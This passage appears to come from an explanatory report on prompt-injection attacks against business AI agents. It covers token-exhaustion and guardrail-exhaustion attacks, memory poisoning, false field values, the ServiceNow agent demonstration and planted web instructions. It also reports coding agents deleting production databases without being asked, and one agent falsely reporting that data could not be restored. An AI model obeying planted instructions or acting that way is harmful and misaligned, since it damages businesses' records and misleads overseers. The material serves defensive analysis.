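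The researchers tested agents for shopping, email and operating-system commands, with 50 tasks in each setting. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally completed a shopping task in 30 seconds. When the attack worked, the task took 325 seconds and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens. The model's accuracy was 95% without the attack and 96% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo slowed from 18 seconds to 170, also with no loss of accuracy.

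The attack worked more often when the researchers had access to the model's internal parameters. They estimated that both parts succeeded in 87% of shopping tasks on Llama, where they had that access. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could use only through OpenAI's interface, the estimate was between 30% and 48%, depending on the kind of agent. They normally prepared each text for one task. When they reused a text on other shopping tasks with the same model, it worked in 31% of them.

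These tests are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because the newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, dates from August 2025. The attack also works only if the agent can open any web page. An agent that books orders for cleaning supplies has little use for that ability, and without it could not fetch the attacker's page.

This kind of attack is hard to notice because the AI system still gives correct answers. Agents' safeguards typically react to wrong actions, refusals or forbidden content, and Li and colleagues designed their text to produce none of these. They counted a wrong result as a failure for the attacker, because an error can end the job early and save the victim the cost of the remaining work. At the wholesaler, the validation code would accept the order, the warehouse would pack the right goods and the café would have no reason to complain about them.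 Only the processing times and the model supplier's bill would look unusual. Staff might blame the delays on a busy day or a slow model supplier, particularly if only a few orders an hour were affected.

### Tools that prolong the work and enlarge the bill

An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools can add much more work. For example, the wholesaler's agent might use another company's service to check delivery addresses. An attacker could gain control of that service by breaking into it, but not just by sending an email.

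Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious versions of tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The tools still did their jobs, but the agent had to call them several times, and write a long text with each call, before they returned the real result. Limits on the length of a single answer do not prevent this, because the agent can produce a long answer at every call.

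The researchers tested the tools on six models with 464 requests from two public collections. In one collection, Llama 3.3 70B wrote an average of 260 tokens per request with the normal tools and 81,830 with the malicious ones, or 315 times as many. Across models and collections, the malicious tools multiplied the number of tokens by 66 to 658. They drew the models into the long chain of calls and still led to the right answer in 76% to 96% of requests. The models completed 84% to 100% of requests with the normal tools.

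The attack also slowed down work that didn't use the malicious tools. A harmless task running on the same computers ran at about half its normal speed on average. A business that runs its own model would have the same problem, since one agent's long job takes memory and processing time from the others. A business that buys access by the token would mainly see a larger bill, but suppliers often cap how many tokens an account can use per minute, and one job could use up the allowance that the others share.

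These measurements come from a simulated agent that used one tool per request. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in working systems with several tools and longer tasks.

A tool can also raise costs by returning too much text, which the software then sends to the model again at every later step. Zhang, Xia and their co-authors measured this in 243 runs on six model families. In the most extreme run, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens over the whole job as in its first call. That ratio exaggerates the financial damage, because a job with a short first call can reach a high ratio at little cost. At list prices, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, while the most expensive harmless job cost $0.025. If all 600 of the wholesaler's daily orders cost $3.40 each, the day's bill would be $2,040 instead of at most $15.

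The wholesaler cannot solve the problem by deleting the history, because some tasks depend on earlier results. Agents completed only 2 of 12 such tasks when the software deleted the history. When it kept a shortened version, they completed 10 of 12 with one supplier's model and 11 of 12 with another's. Shortening the history also helps against a simpler attack, which uses a long attachment and requires no control of a tool. If a customer's 5,000-token attachment stays in the history for all 20 calls of a job, the model rereads it on each call, for a total of 100,000 tokens.

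### Exhausting the guardrail

Some guardrails are LLMs that examine each action an agent proposes, together with the text that led to it, before the agent can act. A hostile document can therefore reach the guardrail even if it has no effect on the main model. The previous section described strings that make a guardrail reject harmless requests. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found text that delays the guardrail's decision for a long time (*From Shield to Target*, 2026).

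Guardrail models usually follow a fixed sequence in which they list possible risks, assess each one and then give a verdict. The planted text imitates and extends this sequence, and the guardrail model carries out the additional analysis. Six older methods increased the guardrail's output by no more than 20%. Adding an unrelated puzzle, for example, had little effect because the guardrail inspected the puzzle instead of trying to solve it.

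The attacker only needs to place the text in something the agent will read. The researchers developed their texts on one open guardrail model, then used them unchanged on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Those eight models produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. The researchers also adapted the texts to four complete agent systems. The longest delays they recorded were 18 times the normal time for an agent that operates a desktop computer, 36 times for one that writes code, 131 times for one that uses the web and 148 times for a group of cooperating agents.

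If the wholesaler's guardrail normally takes one second, a 148-fold slowdown would hold up an action for almost two and a half minutes. If several workers shared the guardrail, other orders would wait too. Adding workers would not help, because they would wait for the same guardrail. In the test with cooperating agents, requests queued behind the slow one and the whole system handled less work.

A more capable guardrail may not help either. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models sometimes reasoned for even longer because they followed the planted structure more closely. But in the tests of jammed retrieval systems, newer models generally resisted better.

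### Limits on time, steps and spending

Every business that runs an agent has reason to set a limit that caps the cost of each job. But when an agent reaches its limit, the software stops it before the job is done. An order that would have arrived late and cost too much, for example, fails instead.

Setting the limit is difficult because some legitimate jobs also take a long time. Li, Mu and their co-authors tested a monitor on the Llama shopping agent. The monitor measured how much reasoning the agent normally did in one step and stopped any job in which a step exceeded the average by a chosen number of standard deviations (a measure of how much the amount normally varies).

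| Monitor stops a job above | Attacks that succeed | Harmless jobs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 87% | 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 80% | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 70% | 84% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 58% | 72% |
| 1 standard deviation | 38% | 55% |

The strictest setting stopped nearly half the harmless jobs and still let more than a third of the attacks through. Those attacks got through partly because they spread the extra reasoning over many steps. At one setting, a filter that removed text unrelated to the task reduced successful attacks from 87% to 48%, but the agent's accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 95% to 64%. The wholesaler could probably do better with a limit on total time, because its orders are more alike than shopping tasks are. If nearly all of them take about 20 seconds, a 60-second limit would stop few legitimate orders.

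In *Beyond Max Tokens*, limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the damage from each job but did not stop the malicious tools. For most models, the attack used as much of the allowance as it could while still letting the task finish.

Fixed spending limits can also keep legitimate jobs from finishing. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent using the model Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 jobs with a fixed cap of $0.10, and 22 under a policy that allowed more spending as the job progressed. Such a policy needs a measure of progress that planted text cannot falsify, because false progress reports were among the texts that prolonged jobs in the LoopTrap tests. A record in the ERP system would be a safer measure than the model's own estimate.

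Designers also have to decide what happens when a guardrail runs out of time. If the system lets the action through, an attacker can use the delay to get a harmful action past the check. If it blocks the action, the attacker has stopped the order.

Retries can make a time limit worse than no limit. Suppose the wholesaler stops any order after 60 seconds, but its worker attempts the order five times, as it does after other failures. A hostile message that would have taken 200 seconds without a limit now takes 300, so an attacker needs only eight such messages an hour, rather than twelve, to keep the worker fully occupied. The limit only saves time if the software treats an order that exceeds it as a poison message and sets it aside after the first attempt. Each hostile message would then take 60 seconds, and the attacker would need 40 an hour.

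## How can planted text alter or delete business records?

A hostile document can make the wholesaler's records wrong without slowing its system. For example, the café's order might go through in the usual 20 seconds, but with 4 tubs in the ERP system instead of 40. Planted text can cause this by leading the model to enter a false value in a field. If the model is part of an agent, the text can also lead it to make a tool call that changes or deletes a record unrelated to the document. If the system keeps notes or old messages, it may store a false statement or an instruction that the model reads again with later orders.

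### False values in the fields a model fills in

The form-filling version can only create new orders, but it can still put a false record in another customer's account. The wholesaler's validation code accepts any known customer number, including a rival café's. If a planted instruction leads the model to write that number on the form, the worker books the order to the rival's account.

Planted text is useful to an attacker when a genuine customer sends the file, since an attacker who writes the whole order can just type a false value. For example, an order template may contain a hidden line. A café owner types 40 into the template, and both the owner and a clerk who opens the PDF see 40, but the hidden line leads the model to enter 4. The parser makes the line harder to detect because it passes only plain characters to the model. As *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out, the evidence against a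 piece of text may lie in the file's layout, fonts or internal structure, and the model receives none of these.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested how often planted text corrupts the documents that industrial companies exchange. They had five models turn source documents into six kinds of structured record, including hazard summaries for chemicals, summaries of suppliers' quotations, quality-control reports and customs classifications. The models were a version of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and three small open models. They put the planted text either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt, and it succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The success rate was 73.2% at the end of the prompt and 57.0% inside the document, which is the relevant figure for orders that arrive by email.

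| Aim of the planted text | Success rate, lowest to highest of the six tasks | Success rate on Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Replace true information with false | 74–97% | 45% |
| Leave out required information | 27–78% | 5% |
| Change the structure of the output | 61–71% | 1% |
| Reveal information that should stay out | 61–71% | 2% |
| Replace part of the original task | 36–58% | 0% |

False information got into GPT-4o's output in every trial. Watson and her co-authors suggest that this kind of text works well because it looks like the real corrections customers send, such as a note that the café has moved and the address on the letterhead is out of date.

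The figures may overstate how often falsification succeeded, because the researchers counted successes by searching the output for telltale text. A model that quoted the planted text while rejecting it might have been counted as a success. In one procurement task, Claude Sonnet kept the correct price and added a warning about the attempted change, but the warning repeated the false price. The researchers also wrote the source documents with the help of the models, and they call the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. The results support the claim that false corrections are harder to resist than open commands more strongly than they support any particular model's failure rate.

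The security company Shinobi reports that a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a client's system, found that false values could have sent unsafe goods to shops (Mound, 2026, *How a 30-Word PDF Approved Unsafe Products for Shipment*). Shinobi published the account to show what its testing product can find and does not name the client, so outsiders cannot check it.

According to Mound, a global retailer used an LLM to read laboratory reports on its products. The model returned yes-or-no values, including whether the product had passed its test, and other software used them to decide whether the product could ship. Shinobi's testers submitted a PDF that contained no laboratory report, only 30 words stating the conclusions the system was supposed to draw from one. The model returned a pass, though the system marked the laboratory as unrecognised, probably because the PDF did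 not name one. Several earlier attempts had failed or changed only a value or two, and the testers needed a valid login, which a supplier would have. The article's title suggests that an unsafe product shipped because of the test, but none did.

The attacker did not need a convincing forgery of a complete report, which might have fooled a clerk too. Mound blames a design in which the model both read the report and decided whether the product had passed. He recommends that the model return only the measured values and that ordinary code compare them with the legal limits. This would have stopped the 30-word PDF, which contained no measurements, but not a report with plausible invented ones. The retailer could only detect those by checking with the laboratory.

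### Tool calls that change other records

The wholesaler's "update order" tool takes an order number and a new quantity, and the agent's model supplies both. An email about one order can therefore lead the model to change a different order, or a hundred others.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists an extreme form of this attack as technique AML.T0101 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In this technique, called *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an adversary destroys data through an agent tool that can make changes. The adversary may destroy files on specific systems or in large numbers across a network to interrupt access to systems and services. MITRE therefore treats deletion mainly as an attack on availability, although it also damages the integrity of the records. An agent that misunderstands a genuine request can do the same harm without an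 attacker.

Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed in 2025 that a person can use planted text to reach records they have no right to open. He tested Now Assist, a set of AI agents from ServiceNow, whose software large companies use to manage support tickets and other internal records.

Costello gave an administrator access to two agents that ServiceNow supplied. One read and categorised support tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update many kinds of records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he submitted a ticket whose description contained an instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, using other agents if necessary.

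The attack began when the administrator asked the first agent to work on the ticket. That agent could not change records, but ServiceNow's software lets agents find others that have the abilities they lack. The Record Management agent read the confidential ticket and wrote its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator's role.

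The agents could do this because Now Assist agents have the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, unless the business configures them differently. Here the administrator started it, and the software did not check the privileges of the person who wrote the ticket. This makes the agents confused deputies, as David C described them.

Three default settings let one agent call on the other. The default language model supported searching for other agents, the software put all agents on the same chat channel into one team, and it made every published agent available to the rest of its team. These defaults alone were not enough for the attack. Costello had deployed the agents, and he says such attacks succeed only when tools run without a person's approval. ServiceNow has a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval, but it is off by default.

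ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed the behaviours were design choices. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, Costello said the discovery was alarming because this was expected behaviour under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2025) says that businesses can have people oversee tools that perform sensitive actions.

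Costello's article advertises AgentGuard, AppOmni's product for monitoring ServiceNow agents, so AppOmni gains if customers worry about these settings. Because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, the main disagreement is over whether ServiceNow should prevent it through safer defaults or each customer should do so through its own configuration. Costello does not say how often the attack worked. MIT's AI Agent Index, a survey of commercial agents, classes his work as risk research, not an incident report. ServiceNow later removed the Record Management agent, after AppOmni reported a separate flaw in October 2025 that let outsiders impersonate users.

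The test also shows why corruption and data theft can be hard to separate. A single change by the agent put unauthorised text in one ticket and disclosed the contents of another. ServiceNow's access rules protected the confidential ticket, but that protection did not apply to its text once it was copied into a ticket with a different owner. The ordinary user could read the copy inside the company's system, so a filter on outgoing email would not have caught it.

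An attacker could cause both harms at the wholesaler by changing the contact address in the café's customer record to their own. The record would then be false, and the café's later order confirmations, including its prices and quantities, would go to the attacker.

### False statements that later jobs read

Text that the system stores can corrupt later orders as well as block them. Suppose an email leads the wholesaler's agent to save a note that the café counts its tubs in cases of ten. If the note is wrong and the agent divides by ten, it will enter each later order for 40 as 4. Those orders are all genuine, so anyone inspecting them would find nothing wrong.

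MITRE lists *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* as a separate technique, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions where an agent's tool will retrieve them. Security researchers have long known that someone with access to an agent's memory can corrupt it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider it more realistic for the attacker to supply text through a tool and for the agent to save that text during its normal work.

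Measurements by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues in *MemoryDojo* (2026) suggest that the effect of an attack that enters an agent's memory depends heavily on the memory system and can fade. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) claims instead that an attack that persists in memory compromises the application "for good". The *MemoryDojo* researchers gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sequences of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace messaging. They added planted text to one tool result in the first task and then left the agent to work through the rest. They tested five memory systems, each with a plain text and with one that another model had improved through repeated trials.

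| Memory system | Runs in which it stored some of the plain text | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, improved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the systems stored the plain text almost every time, so most of the difference arose later. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, returned planted material in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti did so in only 33%, because its search returns short facts about how things are related, which could leave out the planted text even when the system had stored it in full.

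A test that covers only the task in which the text arrives can underestimate the danger. With the improved text and A-MEM, agents did what the attacker wanted in 19% of the tasks where the text first appeared but in 44% of later ones. When an agent acted on a planted memory, the system could also save a record of that action as a new memory. With A-MEM and the plain text, about 40% of the retrievals that returned planted material included such a record. At the wholesaler, staff who deleted the original note about cases of ten might leave behind a dozen records of orders in which the agent had divided by ten.

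Yang and colleagues also tested memories that already held about 50 harmless conversations, using sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. The planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta, but with Memora, 45% of the sequences contained at least one affected task. An agent with a long history with the café would therefore probably be harder to mislead than one that starts with an empty memory, though not immune.

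In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to the order desk, in which a user gives an assistant a document containing planted text. They tried to plant false memories about the user, using 700 combinations of document and memory and a reusable text they had refined over many trials. When the memory concerned an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 stored it 91.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it 6.5% of the time. False memories intended for operational sabotage were among the easiest to plant.

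A stored memory mainly affected later requests on the same subject. In the tests with agents, a second model that selected relevant memories chose the false one for 94% to 98% of related requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When an agent received the memory with a related request, it acted as the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases. For related requests, the researchers put the success rate of the whole attack, from document to action, at 3% to 66%, depending on the model. The need for a related request would limit the damage for somebody who uses an assistant for many purposes, but it would help much less at the wholesaler, whose agent handles similar requests for tubs of detergent all day.

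Stricter instructions about what to remember helped some models, but not reliably. One set of instructions reduced the rate at which the model Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about preferences and behaviour to 6.2%. When Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the planted text to those instructions, the rate rose to 64.6%. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that filters that check each memory before the system stores it performed much worse when the harm did not come from a single false entry, for instance when several entries were harmful only in combination. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were also easier to exploit.

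A business may have such a memory without having decided to use one. ServiceNow's reference list of agent settings (2025) shows long-term memory as off by default but "episodic" memory as on. When episodic memory is on, the software stores memories of past interactions and uses them in future ones.

### Open deletion and silent alteration

If an agent deleted all the wholesaler's open orders, the warehouse would soon have nothing to pick and staff would start looking for the cause. The damage would be serious, but its extent would be fairly clear. The wholesaler could restore the orders from a backup or process the original emails again.

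Silent alteration does less damage in an hour but can continue for weeks. The orders are all still there, and warehouse staff pick whatever quantities the ERP system shows. By the time somebody notices an error, the wholesaler may have sent invoices and bought stock using false figures. Staff do not know which records are false or when the alterations began, so they cannot tell which backup is clean. Restoring an old backup would also lose the genuine changes made since.

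A deletion can also be hard to notice. If an agent deletes one order out of 600, the wholesaler's records look as if the café had never ordered. The café will complain when its delivery does not arrive, just as it will if it receives 4 tubs instead of 40. Errors last longest in records that no outsider sees or has reason to question, such as a customer's credit limit or the stock level at which the wholesaler reorders gloves.

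Automatic limits on an agent's activity are more likely to catch mass deletion than slow alteration. For example, ServiceNow lists a kill switch for runaway agents that is triggered when at least 25 records have each exceeded a limit on agent activity, which is five by default. Even then, the default response is only a warning. An attacker who altered three records a day would be unlikely to trigger it.

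### How long random checks take to find an altered order

Suppose an attacker has three of the wholesaler's 600 orders altered every day, and staff compare 20 randomly chosen orders a day with the customers' original files. The chance that a particular altered order is outside the sample is 580/600. The chance that all three are outside it on the same day is:

(580 × 579 × 578) / (600 × 599 × 598) ≈ 0.903

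Staff therefore have about a 10% chance of catching at least one altered order on any given day. On average, they find the first one after about ten days, by which time the system contains about 30 altered orders. There is a 13% chance that they will have found nothing after 20 days.

| Orders altered per day | Chance of finding one that day | Average days until the first find | Orders altered by then |
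|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 29% | 3.5 | 35 |
| 30 | 65% | 1.5 | 46 |

An attacker who alters fewer orders each day stays hidden for longer but does not get many more altered before staff find one. Staff check one order in 30, so when the attacker works slowly, they find the first altered order after about 30 alterations, however many days that takes. If staff checked 60 orders a day instead of 20, and the attacker altered three a day, they would find the first altered order in less than four days on average, after about 11 alterations.

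The calculation assumes that the attacker keeps up the same pace, that staff choose orders at random and that nobody else notices a problem. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic for wrong quantities, because a café that receives 4 tubs will call within a day or two. It is more realistic for a price that is slightly wrong in the customer's favour.

The calculation also assumes that staff recognise every altered order they check and treat it as a sign of an attack. If they recognise only half, the average delay doubles to about 20 days and the number of altered orders to about 60. They will recognise none if they compare the ERP entry with the form the model filled in, because both show 4. Even a clerk who opens the café's PDF and sees 40 may accept the agent's note about cases of ten as the explanation.

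## Has this happened to real businesses?

A limited search of news reports up to early October 2026 found no confirmed case in which a planted file or message halted a company's orders or corrupted its records. However, people have planted destructive instructions on websites and, in one case, in a popular programming tool. Researchers have also made business software misbehave to show that an outsider could do it, and AI agents have deleted companies' data by accident.

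Neither an accident nor an attempted attack proves that an attack on the wholesaler would work. An accident can show how much an agent is able to destroy, while an attempt can be evidence that somebody wants to cause such damage.

| Kind of event | Attacker | Damage to a business | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | None | Yes | A coding agent deletes a car-rental database |
| Demonstration | A researcher, usually on a test system | None intended | The ServiceNow ticket that exposed another ticket's text |
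| Attempt outside a test | Yes | None confirmed | Hidden deletion commands on web pages |
| Attack that caused loss | Yes | Yes | No confirmed case of halted orders or corrupted records |

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using.

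ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* summarises a post about the events by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

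To give Railway a command, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one on the user's computer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that this token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project. He partly blames Railway's design, which did not make clear which kind of token to choose.

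The agent then sent one command. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live data, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

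PocketOS's regular backups were on the same volume and were lost with it. Techzine reports that the newest remaining backup was months old. Rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could find no record of customers who had arrived to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Techzine describes hours of disruption while people reconstructed records by hand.

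Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Techzine says that nobody could fully recover the data from the past few months. Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered the database and that the customer was "back up with all their data". His account is the better evidence, since Railway did the recovery and he explains how it was possible. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own backups. ITPro and Tom's Hardware also report that PocketOS got its data back. Techzine may have described the situation before Railway finished, when Crane could see only the old restore point.

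The rescue depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a database command asked for the same help. The customer was told that the two situations were very different, because Railway had safeguards for deleting a whole volume. If the wholesaler's agent deleted orders through the ERP system, the wholesaler's position would be closer to that customer's than to PocketOS's.

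No outsider took part in the PocketOS deletion. The incident shows how much a misdirected agent with a powerful token could destroy, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have misdirected this agent. An attacker would have had to get the agent to read their text and act on it, and nobody tested whether that was possible.

### Other accidents

A similar incident happened before PocketOS lost its database. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from written requests, deleted a live database during a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who said he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. As with PocketOS, the agent made a mistake and no attacker was involved.

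*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 incidents involving AI agents but no attacker. According to a Russian news report, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found real damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. In almost all cases, the agent could use a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running a dangerous command.

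Cyera sells tools for controlling agents, so it benefits if people worry about these numbers. Public reports also vary in quality. In September 2026, for example, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that the developer later removed.

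An agent that only fills in order forms has no command line, so most of these accidents could not happen at the wholesaler in the same way. They are more relevant to the programmers who maintain the wholesaler's systems, if those programmers use coding agents and keep the passwords to the ERP database on the same computer.

### Demonstrations on business software

Researchers have shown that ordinary business messages can carry an attack. The ServiceNow test used a support ticket, and Shinobi's testers used a PDF in place of a laboratory report. ThreatCluster's *AI Email Summarizers Vulnerable to Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a test in which the security company Forcepoint hid instructions in the formatting of emails and had AI tools summarise them. Every test produced an altered summary, with changes including inflated invoice amounts and wrong dates.

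A clerk at the wholesaler who paid an invoice from such a summary would pay the wrong amount, even though the original shows the correct one.

Two other demonstrations mainly threatened privacy. Schneier on Security describes one in which a user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, and the title of a calendar invitation led it to open Zoom and secretly stream video of the user. In the other, text planted in an email made an assistant copy that text into new emails, along with private data. The second attack could also disrupt a business, because one infected mailbox could spread the text to its customers and suppliers.

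In all these tests, the researchers knew that an AI system would read their message. They could also choose the system's settings or keep trying until something worked. A criminal who writes to a company for the first time usually knows much less about what happens to the email.

### The instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

One attacker got a destructive instruction into Amazon Q, a commercial AI coding assistant, though not through a business document. Amazon Q is made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and programmers can install it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a common program for writing software. The extension's code is public on the website GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes but should not be able to add them without approval.

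On 13 July 2025, someone using the name lkmanka58 submitted a change to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code. This person later claimed to have received administrator credentials "on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the system that built the extension contained a GitHub token with more rights than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code, which AWS's release process automatically included in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

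The new code contained an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources, including stored data, virtual servers and user accounts at AWS. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the text presented the deletion as cleaning up the system. If a company ran its ordering system on AWS and one of its programmers had used the assistant with full access, the instruction could have stopped the company's business.

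AWS says that the code reached users but changed nothing in any customer's systems because a syntax error stopped it from running. The company revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a replacement. AWS had an interest in finding no damage, but its explanation is easier to check than most such statements because the code was public. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers the extension's whole history, so it does not show how many people received version 1.84.0.

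A stranger with only an email address could not have done this, because the attacker needed the right to change Amazon's code. Training a model to favour its developers' instructions over text in a document would not have helped, because the attacker's instruction would have reached the model from the assistant's own software, as the developers' instructions do.

### Planted instructions on web pages and in emails

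Most counts of attempts come from web pages, which anyone can search. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They reviewed the matches to exclude articles that only discussed such instructions, and found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

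| Aim of the instruction | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Keep AI from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether the reader is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions had several aims. Disruptive instructions usually asked for meaningless output, and the most common text, with 3,504 copies, asked for random numbers. Only 157 instructions (1% of the total) contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database's tables. They came from 24 sites and mainly targeted customer-support agents. Khodayari and colleagues consider this a serious risk because such agents may have access to customer data and transactions.

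Few of these texts resemble an attack on an order desk. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about 80% of the instructions on their own sites. Across all sources, about half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a web server sends with a page. An emailed order has no HTTP headers. The main targets were programs that copy web content, so many of the instructions serve more to keep those programs out than to sabotage a particular business. In the researchers' trials, even the most susceptible models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time.

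A search for stock phrases will mainly find blunt commands. It would miss a sentence telling the wholesaler that the café now counts its tubs in cases of ten, even though models are more likely to act on false corrections like this than on blunt commands.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a much larger share of destructive instructions. In its data, 14.2% of the planted instructions were meant to destroy data and 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output. One of the 12 cases it describes is a hidden command to delete a database. Another combines a command to erase all files with one that would crash the computer, apparently to punish programs that copy the site.

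The difference between 1% and 14.2% doesn't show an increase, because the two groups searched different material and sorted it differently. Unit 42 also gives its percentages without a total. It rates severity by the intent behind a text, so a hidden line can count as "critical" even if no agent able to delete anything has ever read it.

In April 2026, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live websites. One told AI systems to delete a directory that probably held backups, and two were meant to make them refuse to answer. Sewani says that each attack ends with a real action, but he documents only the planted texts and no AI system that obeyed one. Adding the companies' cases together would count at least one twice, because Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list a website that asks AI agents to send its owner $5,000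 through PayPal.

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl and published its findings the same month. Some sites contained commands to delete all the files on the reader's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. It attributed most of what it found to individuals running experiments or playing pranks. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, a crude version of the slowdown attacks that researchers have tested. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the underlying counts, so the increase may be only a handful of pages.

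Emails are closer to the wholesaler's situation, but the attempts found in them have a different purpose. Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the planted instructions that the email security company Sublime has seen try to make AI filters classify a malicious message as harmless. A specialist told IT Brew that in one week he had seen a few dozen phishing emails with harmless text hidden in them for the same purpose, in one case a whole romance novel, but that he had not seen this work.

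None of these studies counts planted instructions in orders, invoices or other business files. Researchers can download an archive of the web, but they have no similar way to search the mailboxes of thousands of wholesalers.

### Why a successful attack might stay hidden

Some reported attacks come close to sabotage through a planted document. According to an essay on Schneier on Security, people have manipulated AI agents into transferring cryptocurrency to an attacker's wallet, but this is theft, and the essay does not say whether a planted document was involved. In September 2026, Noticia's *В Испании расследуют первую атаку ИИ на персональные данные*, another Russian-language report, described an attack in Spain in which an AI agent with valid login details was able to alter personal data and open invoices. The agent was the attacker's tool, not a business system misled by a document,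 and Spain's data protection agency had not yet verified the victim's account.

The lack of a confirmed case may mean that such attacks are rare. Criminals have easier ways to make money, such as sending a false invoice to a clerk, and perhaps few businesses yet let an AI system change important records without a person's approval. Google similarly believes that attackers used to consider planted instructions exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often failed to carry out the harmful action.

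Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. If the café receives 4 tubs instead of 40, the wholesaler's staff will probably blame a typing error or a misreading by the model. To find the cause, somebody has to compare the original file, including any text that is invisible on the screen, with what the model received. A business that keeps only the finished order can't do this.

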